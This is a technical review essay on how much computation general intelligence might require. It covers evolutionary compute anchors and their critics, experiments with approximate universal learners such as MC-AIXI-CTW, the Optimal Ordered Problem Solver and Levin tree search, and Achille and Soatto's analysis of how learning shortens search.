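Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is evidence of this sort. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use on their own, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us. Observers necessarily find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not necessarily in octopuses. This evidence is limited because the wormlike ancestor already had neurons.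 If evolving neurons was the unlikely step, all these lineages inherited the result. Crow intelligence may also be a kind that doesn't scale up to ours.

The other evidence is when intelligence evolved. Suppose it required n hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce intelligence, and roughly 1.1 billion habitable years remain. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it does so this early is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That is about 21% for seven steps, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson, and about three in ten billion for a hundred steps.

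We can therefore rule out a history with hundreds of hard steps. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could still be arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. Their case is stronger for the period after the first nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most to engineers. Ahuja and Schmidt report one attempt to quantify the correction, by Ege Erdil, which adds at most six orders of magnitude and so raises the limit to 10⁴⁷.

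### The world outside the neurons

*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that the estimate leaves out the environment in which brains evolved. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as its own workings. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, but anyone who reruns it on a computer has to use additional computation to simulate one.

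Nuño Sempere does not know how much computation simulating the environment would add, and his two examples differ greatly in how much they would need. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second. Running one copy for the whole of evolutionary time would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible next to the 10⁴¹ for the brains. But 10²¹ worms won't fit into one copy. If each worm had its own, the environment would take 50 million times as many operations as the brains, and the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Sempere's other example is a simulation of the whole Earth in as much detail as today's weather models. Ahuja and Schmidt list an even more demanding proposal, a simulation of the Earth's molecules, at 10⁶⁰ operations. They spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's numbers and gave up.

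Shulman and Bostrom had already replied to this worry. They argued that a faithful copy of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence, and that engineers could use a simpler one designed to reward abstract reasoning. They seem right to me about the engineering, but their reply changes the argument.

If we base an upper limit on what evolution did, we don't have to guess what engineers could do, as we would if the limit relied on a specially designed world.

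Jennifer Lin's prize-winning review of Cotra's report raises the related problem that nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Evolution had such a space in genomes and the chemistry that turns them into bodies. Baum argues that the organisation of the genome was itself a valuable discovery. That discovery came before the first neuron, and Cotra's count leaves it out because the count starts later. Even with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers who chose the space badly could again face jumps of 200 bits.

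### How much engineers could save

Evolution was also wasteful, which has the opposite effect of making the estimate too high. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution wasn't selecting specifically for intelligence. Much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could feed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude can't be right for Cotra's total, because it would reduce the whole search to 10¹⁶ operations, which an exascale computer could do in a hundredth of a second.

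Cotra's best evidence is what AI systems have already done. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10²³ operations in training, which is less than one second of evolution at her rate. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 seconds of evolution. Grok 4 can write computer programs, and 50 seconds of worm evolution would not have produced anything that can. However, Grok 4 learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so the comparison overstates what engineers can do from scratch.

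### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have forecast AI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts. In his view, the date depends on when people find the right methods, and a biological total does not help predict that.

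He also cites earlier forecasts of this type as failures, in particular one by Hans Moravec, which he reads as predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, replied in the comments that this was uncharitable. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030, and his dates for AI itself were loose.

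A more useful exchange in the same comments was about whether computation can make up for poor methods. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that used hand-written rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computation helps, and that new methods mainly extend that range. Kosoy saw that this would justify using biological totals as upper limits, if people find the best method for each level of computation fairly quickly and evolution had no access to methods that people can't find. It would not justify predicting a date from a neural network the size of a brain.

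Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defends the report on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Yudkowsky's objection weakens the dates much more than the limit. Only the limit matters for the 2012 argument, and Lin's missing search space is a bigger threat to it than Yudkowsky's objection.

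### The forecasts since 2020

Cotra combined her anchors with trends in prices, spending and methods, and chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought her report had become less informative, because people could now extrapolate from the abilities of actual systems.

The table compares Grok 4's training run with the anchors, using medians from Cotra's report and Epoch AI's summary of it. The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs by age 32, which Cotra adjusts upwards because machines learn less efficiently than children. The neural network anchors assume a system somewhat larger than the brain, trained on as much data as 2020 trends implied.

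| Anchor | Median, in operations | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Years of fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 20 | 2 |
| Neural network (three versions) | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 20,000 to 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 to 19 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2 million | 10 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 24 |

Grok 4's training run already used about 500 times as much compute as the unadjusted lifetime figure. The medians are for 2020 methods, and Cotra expected better methods to halve the requirements every two to three years. At that rate, Grok 4's run in 2025 was equivalent to a run three to six times as large using 2020 methods, which is still below every median in the table.

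The 24-year figure in the last row is based on growth continuing at a pace that money and electricity may not support for even 12 years. It still differs in kind from the 456 years for a blind search through thousand-bit programs, because 10⁴¹ operations is far below any physical limit.

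## Scaled-down universal learners in experiments

No computer can run time-bounded AIXI or a full universal search on an interesting problem, but since the early 2000s researchers have built reduced versions that run on ordinary machines. Each design gives up some of the original's generality or adds knowledge the original lacked, but still has some proven properties.

### Context trees in place of programs

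AIXI sums over all environment programs and looks ahead over all possible futures, and both steps take exponential amounts of computation. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with context trees instead of programs and samples possible futures instead of going through all of them.

A context tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the most recent ones. At each step, it either gives a probability for the next bit or looks one bit further back, up to a maximum of D bits. There are 2 such trees for D = 1, 5 for D = 2 and 26 for D = 3. Each number is the square of the one before, plus one, so there are about 210 billion trees for D = 6. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D, and the agent used depths of 32 to 96.

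It can still average the predictions of all these trees exactly, thanks to a method from data compression called context tree weighting:

1. Keep one full tree in which each node stands for a context, meaning a particular run of recent bits. Count how often a 0 and a 1 have followed each context. After a zeros and b ones, the node's estimate that the next bit is 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying its successive estimates gives P, the probability that the node assigns to all the bits that followed its context.
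2. Give every node a weighted probability W. At the bottom of the tree, W = P. Higher up, W = ½P + ½W₀W₁, where W₀ and W₁ are the values of the node's two children.
3. The value of W at the top is the probability of the whole history, averaged over all the trees.

At each node, a tree can either stop or look one bit further back, and the two halves of the formula correspond to these options. Multiplying the formula out would give one term for every tree, with a factor of ½ for each choice between them. With D = 2, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of ½ and the other four have ⅛ each, so larger trees count for less, as longer programs do in the universal prior. The method doesn't compute these terms separately, just as (a + b)(c + d) takes one multiplication although it expands to four products. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from top to bottom, so an update takes time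 proportional to D.

The average soon gives most of its weight to the right tree. Suppose D = 1 and the history is 20 alternating bits, ten of which followed a 0 and ten a 1. The two trees started with equal weights, but the tree that uses the previous bit now has about 185,000 times the weight of the one that doesn't.

The agent plans by simulating possible futures, drawing percepts from its own predictions. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. With enough simulations, the average rewards converge on the values that a full lookahead would give. Noughts and crosses has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations per cycle, so a full lookahead over nine cycles has more than 10⁴⁷ branches, but the agent played nearly optimally with 2,500 simulations per move.

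Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if D is large enough and each percept depends, by an unchanging rule, on only a fixed number of recent cycles. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible, although they admit this part of the argument isn't completely rigorous for their agent. Their experiments also depart from the theory, because the agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. That was too few to show the benefit of most exploration, so the agent had to take some actions at random during training.

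They tested it on eight small problems. The table shows how much training and search near-optimal play required, and the average reward per cycle.

| Problem | Training cycles | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze, every cell looks the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Mouse looking for cheese, senses only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
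| Two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| The same, but the agent must first stand up | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, every cell looks the same | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Three-card poker against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

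The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. A player can exploit this by choosing scissors until they lose to rock, then choosing paper. This strategy earns 0.25 a round, the same as the agent's score. In the poker game, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners on all eight problems, but it had five million cycles of practice, which is a lot for a game with three cards.

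The agent's results came mostly from its predictions. Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that compares only the first action of each simulation and chooses the rest at random. It did about as well as the original planner on most of the problems. The clear exception was the tiger problem with the chair, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent did not know the layout of the 17 × 17 maze. Its 16-bit observations covered adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more practice and more simulations.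 It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

AIXI could handle any computable environment, but this agent fails in some very simple ones. If a password appears once and the agent needs it more than 96 bits later, a tree of depth 96 cannot use it. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because a tree large enough to predict them would need far too much experience.

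### Reusing earlier programs

Levin's universal search starts from scratch on every new problem. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* extends it with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which works through a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that succeeds. Later programs can run a stored program, copy and edit it, or make its instructions more likely to be tried in the rest of the search.

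The solver spends half its time extending its most recent program to cover the new task. It spends the other half on new programs, which must solve all the tasks so far. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, and no program receives more than that share of the total time. If a program has probability P and solves the task in t steps, the solver needs at most about 8t/P steps. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from splitting the time in half, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs. This guarantee is much like universal search's, but a useful stored program can raise P.

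Schmidhuber tested the solver on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with n disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a short program can produce them for any n. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it, calling itself for the first and last steps.

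Without preparation, the solver could not solve the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a 1.5 GHz personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, and it found a general program for this in about 0.3 days. Two to three days later, it had a ten-instruction program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, and within another day it had run this program on every puzzle up to 30 disks. The whole search took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

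The earlier task helped because its solution also called itself. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of all the instructions in that stored solution, and the other seven then build the Hanoi procedure. The first three had a combined probability of only 0.003, which made the complete program about 300 times harder to find. Schmidhuber still estimates that the training sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, so the change in probabilities must have made the other seven instructions about 300,000 times more likely.

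A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or five years of growth in computing power at fourfold a year. But Schmidhuber helped the solver. He picked the first task to teach it about recursion (programs that call themselves), and before each set of tasks he raised the probabilities of the instructions that would be useful. In a longer report, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, he also notes that the solver's solutions to the smaller cases did not help it find the general ones-and-twos program.

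Once the solver has a general program, the time spent finding it soon matters little. A 40-disk puzzle takes about 1.1 × 10¹² moves, more than the 6.8 × 10¹¹ steps of the entire four-day search. Asymptotic optimality is useful in practice here because the program is short and the puzzles it solves are very large.

Schmidhuber thought the next thirty years of faster hardware looked promising for the method, which he expected to scale "in essentially unbeatable fashion". If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, it doubles between 17 and 18 times in thirty years. The language had 73 instructions, so each extra instruction uses up about 6.2 of those doublings if all are equally likely. On the same budget, thirty years of progress would let the search reach programs just under three instructions longer.

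### A short list of good programs

A more drastic approach is to replace the programming language. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber keep Levin's way of dividing time but let the "programs" be anything with a code, such as complete algorithms, parameter settings or the seeds of a random number generator. An expert can then give a promising method a two-bit code, whereas writing it in a general language might take thousands of bits.

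Their experiment used satisfiability problems, in which a solver must determine whether some combination of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. With 250 variables, there are about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ combinations. They combined two existing solvers. G2WSAT is fast when a solution exists but never stops when there is none. Satz-Rand handles both cases but is much slower.

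Satz-Rand received the code 11, and runs of G2WSAT with different random seeds received the codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on. Levin's rule gives a quarter of the time each to 11 and 01, and another quarter to all the longer codes together. No other codes exist, so each quarter becomes a third of the computer's time. The combination can therefore never take more than three times as long as the better solver. On 100 test problems, half of them without a solution, it performed about as well as a perfect choice of solver and seed for each problem, apart from a constant slowdown.

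Running several seeds also protects against bad luck. A solver that finishes in one second nine times out of ten, but otherwise takes 1,000 seconds, averages about 101 seconds. If the first seed gets half the time, the second a quarter and so on, Schaul and Schmidhuber's formula gives an average of 2.25 seconds.

They guarantee that on every problem, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program its language can express. They call the trade-off between generality and speed unresolvable. A more general language means a larger slowdown, while a language containing only one program has no slowdown but leaves nothing to search. A designer can keep all possible programs as a fallback by giving them longer codes. This restores the universal guarantee in theory, but makes the already enormous constant for those programs even larger.

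### Searching with a learned policy

Levin tree search applies the same principle to puzzles, and searches through sequences of moves instead of programs. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, start from a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move in a position. The probability π of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The search always continues with the sequence that has the lowest value of d/π, where d is its length. If the policy gives a solution of length d the probability π, the search examines at most

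d/π

sequences before finding it.

To prove this, let c be the solution's value of d/π. Every sequence examined by the time the search finds the solution has a value of at most c, so its length is at most c times its probability. Of these, the sequences that the search has not yet extended have probabilities that add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c. Every examined sequence is one of these unextended sequences or the beginning of one, so the search examines at most c sequences.

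If the search used probability alone, it could follow an endless line of likely moves and never return to the others. Length has the same role here as running time in Levin's original method.

A good policy greatly lowers the bound. For a puzzle with four possible moves in each position and a solution of 40 moves, a policy that gives all moves equal probability makes π equal to 2⁻⁸⁰ and the bound about 5 × 10²⁵ sequences. A policy that gives each correct move a probability of 0.9 lowers the bound to about 2,700.

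Orseau and colleagues tested the search method on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their policy was a neural network trained on other levels. They compared the search method with LAMA, a leading general-purpose planning program that needs no training.

| Method | Levels solved | Average moves in solution | Positions examined in total |
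|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search with equal probabilities, at most 100,000 positions per level | 88 | 19 | 94.4 million |
| Moves drawn from the network, one attempt per level | 669 | 41.3 | 0.09 million |
| Levin tree search with the network | 1,000 | 39.8 | 6.6 million |
| The same, with 1% random noise in the policy | 1,000 | 39.5 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 51.6 | 3.2 million |

The search thus solved all the levels that the network failed to solve by itself. On 998 of the levels it examined 2.7 million positions, fewer than LAMA, but the other two required nearly four million more. The network had learned from the easier levels, and sometimes gave a wrong move a probability of almost one. Adding a little noise helps because it keeps every move's probability well above zero.

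The comparison also leaves out 3.5 billion steps of training, over 500 times as many as the search took. With training included, LAMA needed far less computation for the 1,000 levels. The training is worthwhile only over many more levels, or on puzzles without a good planner.

### Better policies and intermediate goals

A programmer can also use the bound to train the policy. Adding up d/π over a set of solved puzzles gives an upper limit on the time needed to solve them all, so the policy can be adjusted to minimize this sum. The search solves what it can, the policy learns from those solutions, and the improved search then solves more. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) extends the method with a learned estimate of the distance to the goal.

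*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) replaced the neural network with many small predictors. Each uses one feature of the position, such as whether there is a wall to the left, to give probabilities for the next move. Multiplying these probabilities gives the policy, so any predictor can rule out a move by giving it a very low probability. In a maze, several predictors that only rule out bad moves can together leave one sensible move.

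This policy is easier to train reliably because the training sum is convex in the predictors' settings, so any setting that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Neural networks have no such guarantee. This guarantee covers only solutions that the search has already found, not how well the policy will do on new puzzles.

The new version did well on Sokoban and on the path-drawing puzzles of the video game The Witness. It differed most from the neural network version on the 24-tile sliding puzzle, where it solved every test in a fraction of a second and the neural network version failed most of them. It solved Rubik's cube after examining a few hundred positions, while earlier machine-learning methods examined hundreds of thousands. The aim was to find any solution quickly, not necessarily a short one.

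Long solutions are still a problem because the probabilities of their parts multiply. If the policy gives each half of a solution a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole has a probability of one in a million. A search that recognised the halfway point and started again from there would take about 1,000 steps for each half. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes an algorithm that does this by starting a new search at every position it reaches and dividing the time among the searches according to weights. If the ordinary search takes T steps, the new one takes on the order of q · T^(1/q) in the best case, where q is the number of useful starting points. With T = 10¹² and q = 4, that is about 4,000 steps, ignoring the constant.

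Evolution benefited from the same arithmetic when it built on partial success. The difficulty is recognising a useful intermediate position. The hardest stage sets the bound on the total time, with its own running time divided by the share of time it receives. If every position had the same weight, each share would be too small for the bound to be useful.

The 2024 work left the choice of weights open. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to set them automatically, and a combination of the two. The first groups positions into closely connected regions, such as the rooms of a building, and gives each position a weight of one divided by the size of its region. The search therefore puts more effort into a room when it first enters, and less if it stays there without getting any further. The second gives more weight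 to positions that a learned estimate places nearer the goal.

An earlier approach, from 2025, had neural networks generate explicit intermediate goals, which took a lot of computation and depended on the quality of those goals. Tuero and colleagues report that their methods work in complex puzzles where that approach fails, and learn more efficiently than the alternatives tested. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) extends Levin tree search beyond puzzles, applying it to reasoning steps proposed by a language model, with a limit on the number of queries.

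### What made the searches affordable

All these systems became practical because their designers narrowed the set of candidates or added knowledge about which to try first. Faster computers helped much less. In the 40-move example, a policy that gives each correct move a probability of 0.9 reduces the exponent from 80 bits to about 6. Growth in computing power, at two bits a year, would take 37 years to provide the same gain.

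The running times do not include the computation and human work that produced this knowledge. Learning Sokoban took billions of training steps, and Schaul and Schmidhuber relied on solvers that other researchers had written. Narrowing the search also weakened the guarantees. MC-AIXI-CTW can approach optimal behaviour only in environments that its trees can describe, and the guarantee for practical universal search compares it only with the solvers on its list.

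These results therefore do little to support premise 1 of the 2012 argument, that people already have an algorithm for general intelligence and lack only the hardware. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver came closest to testing this premise, because its experiment still searched a general-purpose programming language. It found a program of ten instructions in four days, with the help of a training task and hand-adjusted probabilities.

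## Using past learning to shorten the search

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver found its program for the Towers of Hanoi about a thousand times faster after it had solved an easier puzzle. Solomonoff described the general principle in the 1980s. Universal search takes on the order of 2ˡ × T steps, where T is the running time of the best solver and l is its length in bits in the programming language being used. A machine that adapts its language to the problems it has already solved can write the next solver in fewer bits, and each bit it saves halves the number of steps.

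A blind search for the earlier 100-bit solver, which runs for a million steps, takes about 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years on an exascale computer. If experience lets the machine write the same solver in 30 bits, the search takes 2³⁰ × 10⁶, or about 10¹⁵ steps, and the computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. Computing power that grows fourfold a year would take 35 years to match this 70-bit saving.

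### Short names for useful procedures

Such a saving could come from reusing parts of earlier solutions. Suppose the language has 32 instructions, so that each takes 5 bits, and the solver is a list of 20 of them. The machine names 32 sequences of instructions that recur in the solutions to earlier problems. There are now 64 names to choose from, so each choice takes 6 bits instead of 5. But if the solver consists of five stored sequences in a row, its length falls from 100 bits to 30.

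Storing sequences lengthens programs that don't use them. A 20-instruction solver that uses none grows from 100 bits to 120, which makes it a million times harder to find. Kraft's inequality makes some such loss unavoidable, because short codes for some programs leave less room for the rest. The machine can limit the loss by keeping both versions of the language and using one bit at the start of each program to mark which version follows. The solver that uses stored sequences then takes 31 bits and the other takes 101, so a bad choice of stored sequences only doubles the search.

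The machine also needs suitable problems to learn from. *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (Solomonoff, 1989) starts with a small set of concepts and trains the machine on a carefully designed sequence of problems. The order matters because, as in evolution, how long the search takes depends mainly on the largest jump from one success to the next. The designer has to know roughly where the sequence should lead.

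In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff lists subjectivity, the universal prior's dependence on the choice of language, among the features that help in building a very general problem solver. That choice gave AIXI its dogmatic priors, but a machine can also use it to store what it has learned.

### Speed-up as shared information

Achille and Soatto (2025) apply Solomonoff's idea to language models in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They consider tasks whose solutions can be checked reliably, such as writing code that passes a given set of tests. A solver can get these right without any learning by trying every candidate until one passes, so learning can only save time.

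A language model solves a problem by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. If the model gives a successful chain h the probability 2^(−ℓ(h)), and the chain is T(h) steps long, finding it takes about 2^ℓ(h) × T(h) steps. Training on data D changes the exponent to ℓ(h|D). Dividing the old time by the new one cancels T(h) and leaves

log₂ (speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) = I(h:D),

which is the information, in bits, that the data and the solution share as far as the model can tell. In the example above, it is 70 bits. A hint in the prompt counts in the same way, so ten bits of good advice make the search about a thousand times faster, and a complete plan leaves only the time needed to carry it out.

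This result follows from the measure of time by simple algebra, and most of the argument is about justifying that measure. A program that tries every 40-bit string takes up to 2⁴⁰ steps. A model that guesses the first 20 bits and tries every option for the rest takes only 2²⁰ steps, but its guess is right with a probability of only 1 in 2²⁰. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a run by its probability, which gives 2⁴⁰ for both methods. The same ratio guides Levin tree search.

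Replacing ℓ with Kolmogorov complexity gives a limit on how much any model could gain. This limit can be far too high because Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. In Hutter's RSA example, the public key determines the two secret primes, and a short program can find them from the key, so a prompt containing the key shares nearly all its information with the solution. The formula then allows an enormous speed-up, although factoring a large key remains impractical.

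### How much there is to learn

A second theorem limits the gain by the complexity of the world. Suppose a process q generates the training data and the new task independently. The data can then help with the task only by revealing something about q, so

log₂ (speed-up) ≤ K(q),

where K(q) is the length of the shortest program for q. If that program has 20 bits, learning can never make the solver more than about a million times faster, however much data it sees.

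In the extreme case, the world's problems come from the universal prior, which can be defined in a few lines even though it gives weight to programs of every length. Achille and Soatto show that the chance of n past solutions sharing more than k bits with a new one is at most proportional to n × 2⁻ᵏ. They conclude that the usual preference for simple explanations is misleading here, because solvers gain most from experience when the world is complex. A simple world is still easy to learn, but learning it saves a solver only a few bits.

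Human writing appears to have no such ceiling. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity of language, two neighbouring texts of n tokens (words or parts of words) share an amount of information that grows as n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. Achille and Soatto extend the law to texts of different lengths. For a training set of n tokens and a solution of T tokens, they obtain

log₂ (speed-up) ≈ T^β − β · T / n^(1−β).

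The first term is the most that learning can save, and the second is the shortfall from having only n tokens of data. The derivation assumes that:

- every task has a reliable check;
- the training data and the new tasks come from the same source;
- the extended form of Hilberg's law holds, as it would if the world contained an unlimited supply of unchanging facts, a few of which come up constantly and most very rarely;
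- the learner recognises a useful fact and memorises it the first time it appears;
- the training set is much longer than the solution, and the learner has enough memory for everything useful in it.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that real training breaks some of these conditions. A model trained on ordinary text may be asked doctoral-level questions, and a learner usually has to see a fact several times before it can tell that the fact is useful.

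They put β at about 0.8 for natural language. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, the first term is then about 1,585 bits, if the law's constant of proportionality is 1. The shortfall is 800 bits with 10⁵ training tokens, 80 bits with 10¹⁰, and 8 bits with 10¹⁵.

Achille and Soatto write that such a solution needs about 100,000 training tokens, which they call realistic for fine-tuning and a clear underestimate for training from scratch. But the figure doesn't follow from their formula, even under ideal conditions. They let the required data grow as the solution's length to the power 1.25, while the formula gives the fifth power. Reducing the shortfall to a single bit would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Every missing bit doubles the search, so making up for 80 missing bits would take 40 years of computing power growing fourfold each year.

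### Unlimited time makes learning unnecessary

The same equation shows how much a solver must learn to meet a deadline. It needs at least

log₂ (search time without learning) − log₂ (time allowed)

bits of useful information. The 100-bit solver takes about 2¹²⁰ steps to find without learning. A machine with a budget of 2⁵⁰ steps must therefore learn 70 bits first, one with 2¹¹⁰ steps must learn 10, and one with 2¹²⁰ steps need not learn anything. Similarly, a chess program with unlimited time can follow every line of play to the end and has no use for training.

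Achille and Soatto warn that models may drift towards this condition as they grow. They call such models savants, because the models would get perfect scores by exhaustive search, without insight that would transfer to other tasks. Plots of accuracy against model size would not reveal the change. They recommend measuring success per unit of computation and training models with a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the search time. They note that developers already train many current reasoning models with a similar penalty, usually to save money.

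The warning is most relevant to short searches. The universe's whole history allows about 2³⁹⁸ operations, so a solver must learn if the untrained search would take more than that. But on a benchmark whose answers a model can find in 2³⁰ trials, people could easily mistake the effect of extra hardware for better understanding.

### Computation spent on the answer

A trained model can still use more computation while answering to raise its chance of success, either by reasoning for longer or by starting again. Suppose it solves a problem within 1,000 tokens 10% of the time, and within 10,000 tokens 15% of the time. If it restarts after every 1,000 tokens, it uses at most 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 tokens on average. If it restarts after every 10,000, the limit is 10,000 / 0.15, or about 67,000. The best cut-off has the lowest ratio of length to probability of success. If that cut-off is unknown,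 following a fixed schedule of short and long attempts increases the expected work by at most a logarithmic factor.

It is better to divide the time among several attempts than to run each one to its end, just as a mathematician might leave a promising proof for a while to try another approach. Achille and Soatto show that if the attempts are programs drawn from a distribution that covers all programs, the average running time is infinite, even if a perfect adviser removes every program that never stops, because rare programs run for so long that they dominate the average.

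How success grows with computation depends on the mixture of problems. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of solving it, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time, a hundred succeed 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always succeed. Plotted against the logarithm of computation, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. A benchmark score adds up many such curves. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems whose searches take between 2²⁰ and 2⁴⁰ steps, with five problems for each doubling in that range. Each doubling of the budget then solves roughly five more problems, so the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation.

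A straight line of this kind means that costs rise rapidly with the score. If a score of 50% costs $1 per problem, 75% costs $32 and 100% costs $1,024. Learning shifts the whole line, so if training saves five bits on every problem, the model reaches 75% for $1 per problem. The line is straight here because the problems in this example are spread evenly by difficulty. A benchmark with most of its problems near one level of difficulty would produce a sudden rise instead.

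Some tasks have better and worse answers rather than right and wrong ones, so the model also has to decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto treat this as a known problem in economics, in which each attempt is a closed box with an uncertain prize and a price for opening it. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and has a 10% chance of producing an answer worth $30. If the best answer so far is worth z dollars, another attempt adds 0.1 × (30 − z) dollars on average, which equals its cost when z is 20. The model should therefore continue while its best answer is worth less than $20. This rule is optimal only if the model can forecast the value of an attempt and the result of one attempt doesn't change the forecast for the next.

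### Networks trained on random programs

No computer can run Solomonoff's method of prediction exactly, but in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter, Orseau, Veness and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate it. They could draw training samples from the universal prior without calculating it, because a universal machine given random bits as its program produces each output with exactly the probability that the prior assigns to it.

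A network then learns to predict the next symbol of these outputs. In training, its log loss on each symbol is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. The average loss is lowest when the network's predictions match those of the weighted mixture of all the programs. If the limits on program length, running time and output length gradually disappear, and if the network can represent and learn the mixture, its predictions converge on Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

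In the experiment, random programs in a language with seven instructions ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced up to 256 symbols. The team also created two easier kinds of data. One came from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The other came from 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The team trained five types of network in three sizes, with 500,000 steps and 128 sequences per step.

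Larger networks generally predicted better. On the context trees, the largest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward) both matched the best possible predictions. On the random programs, every network beat a benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs themselves. They call it rather loose, so beating it does not show that the networks came close to Solomonoff's predictions. The networks did worse on the output of longer programs.

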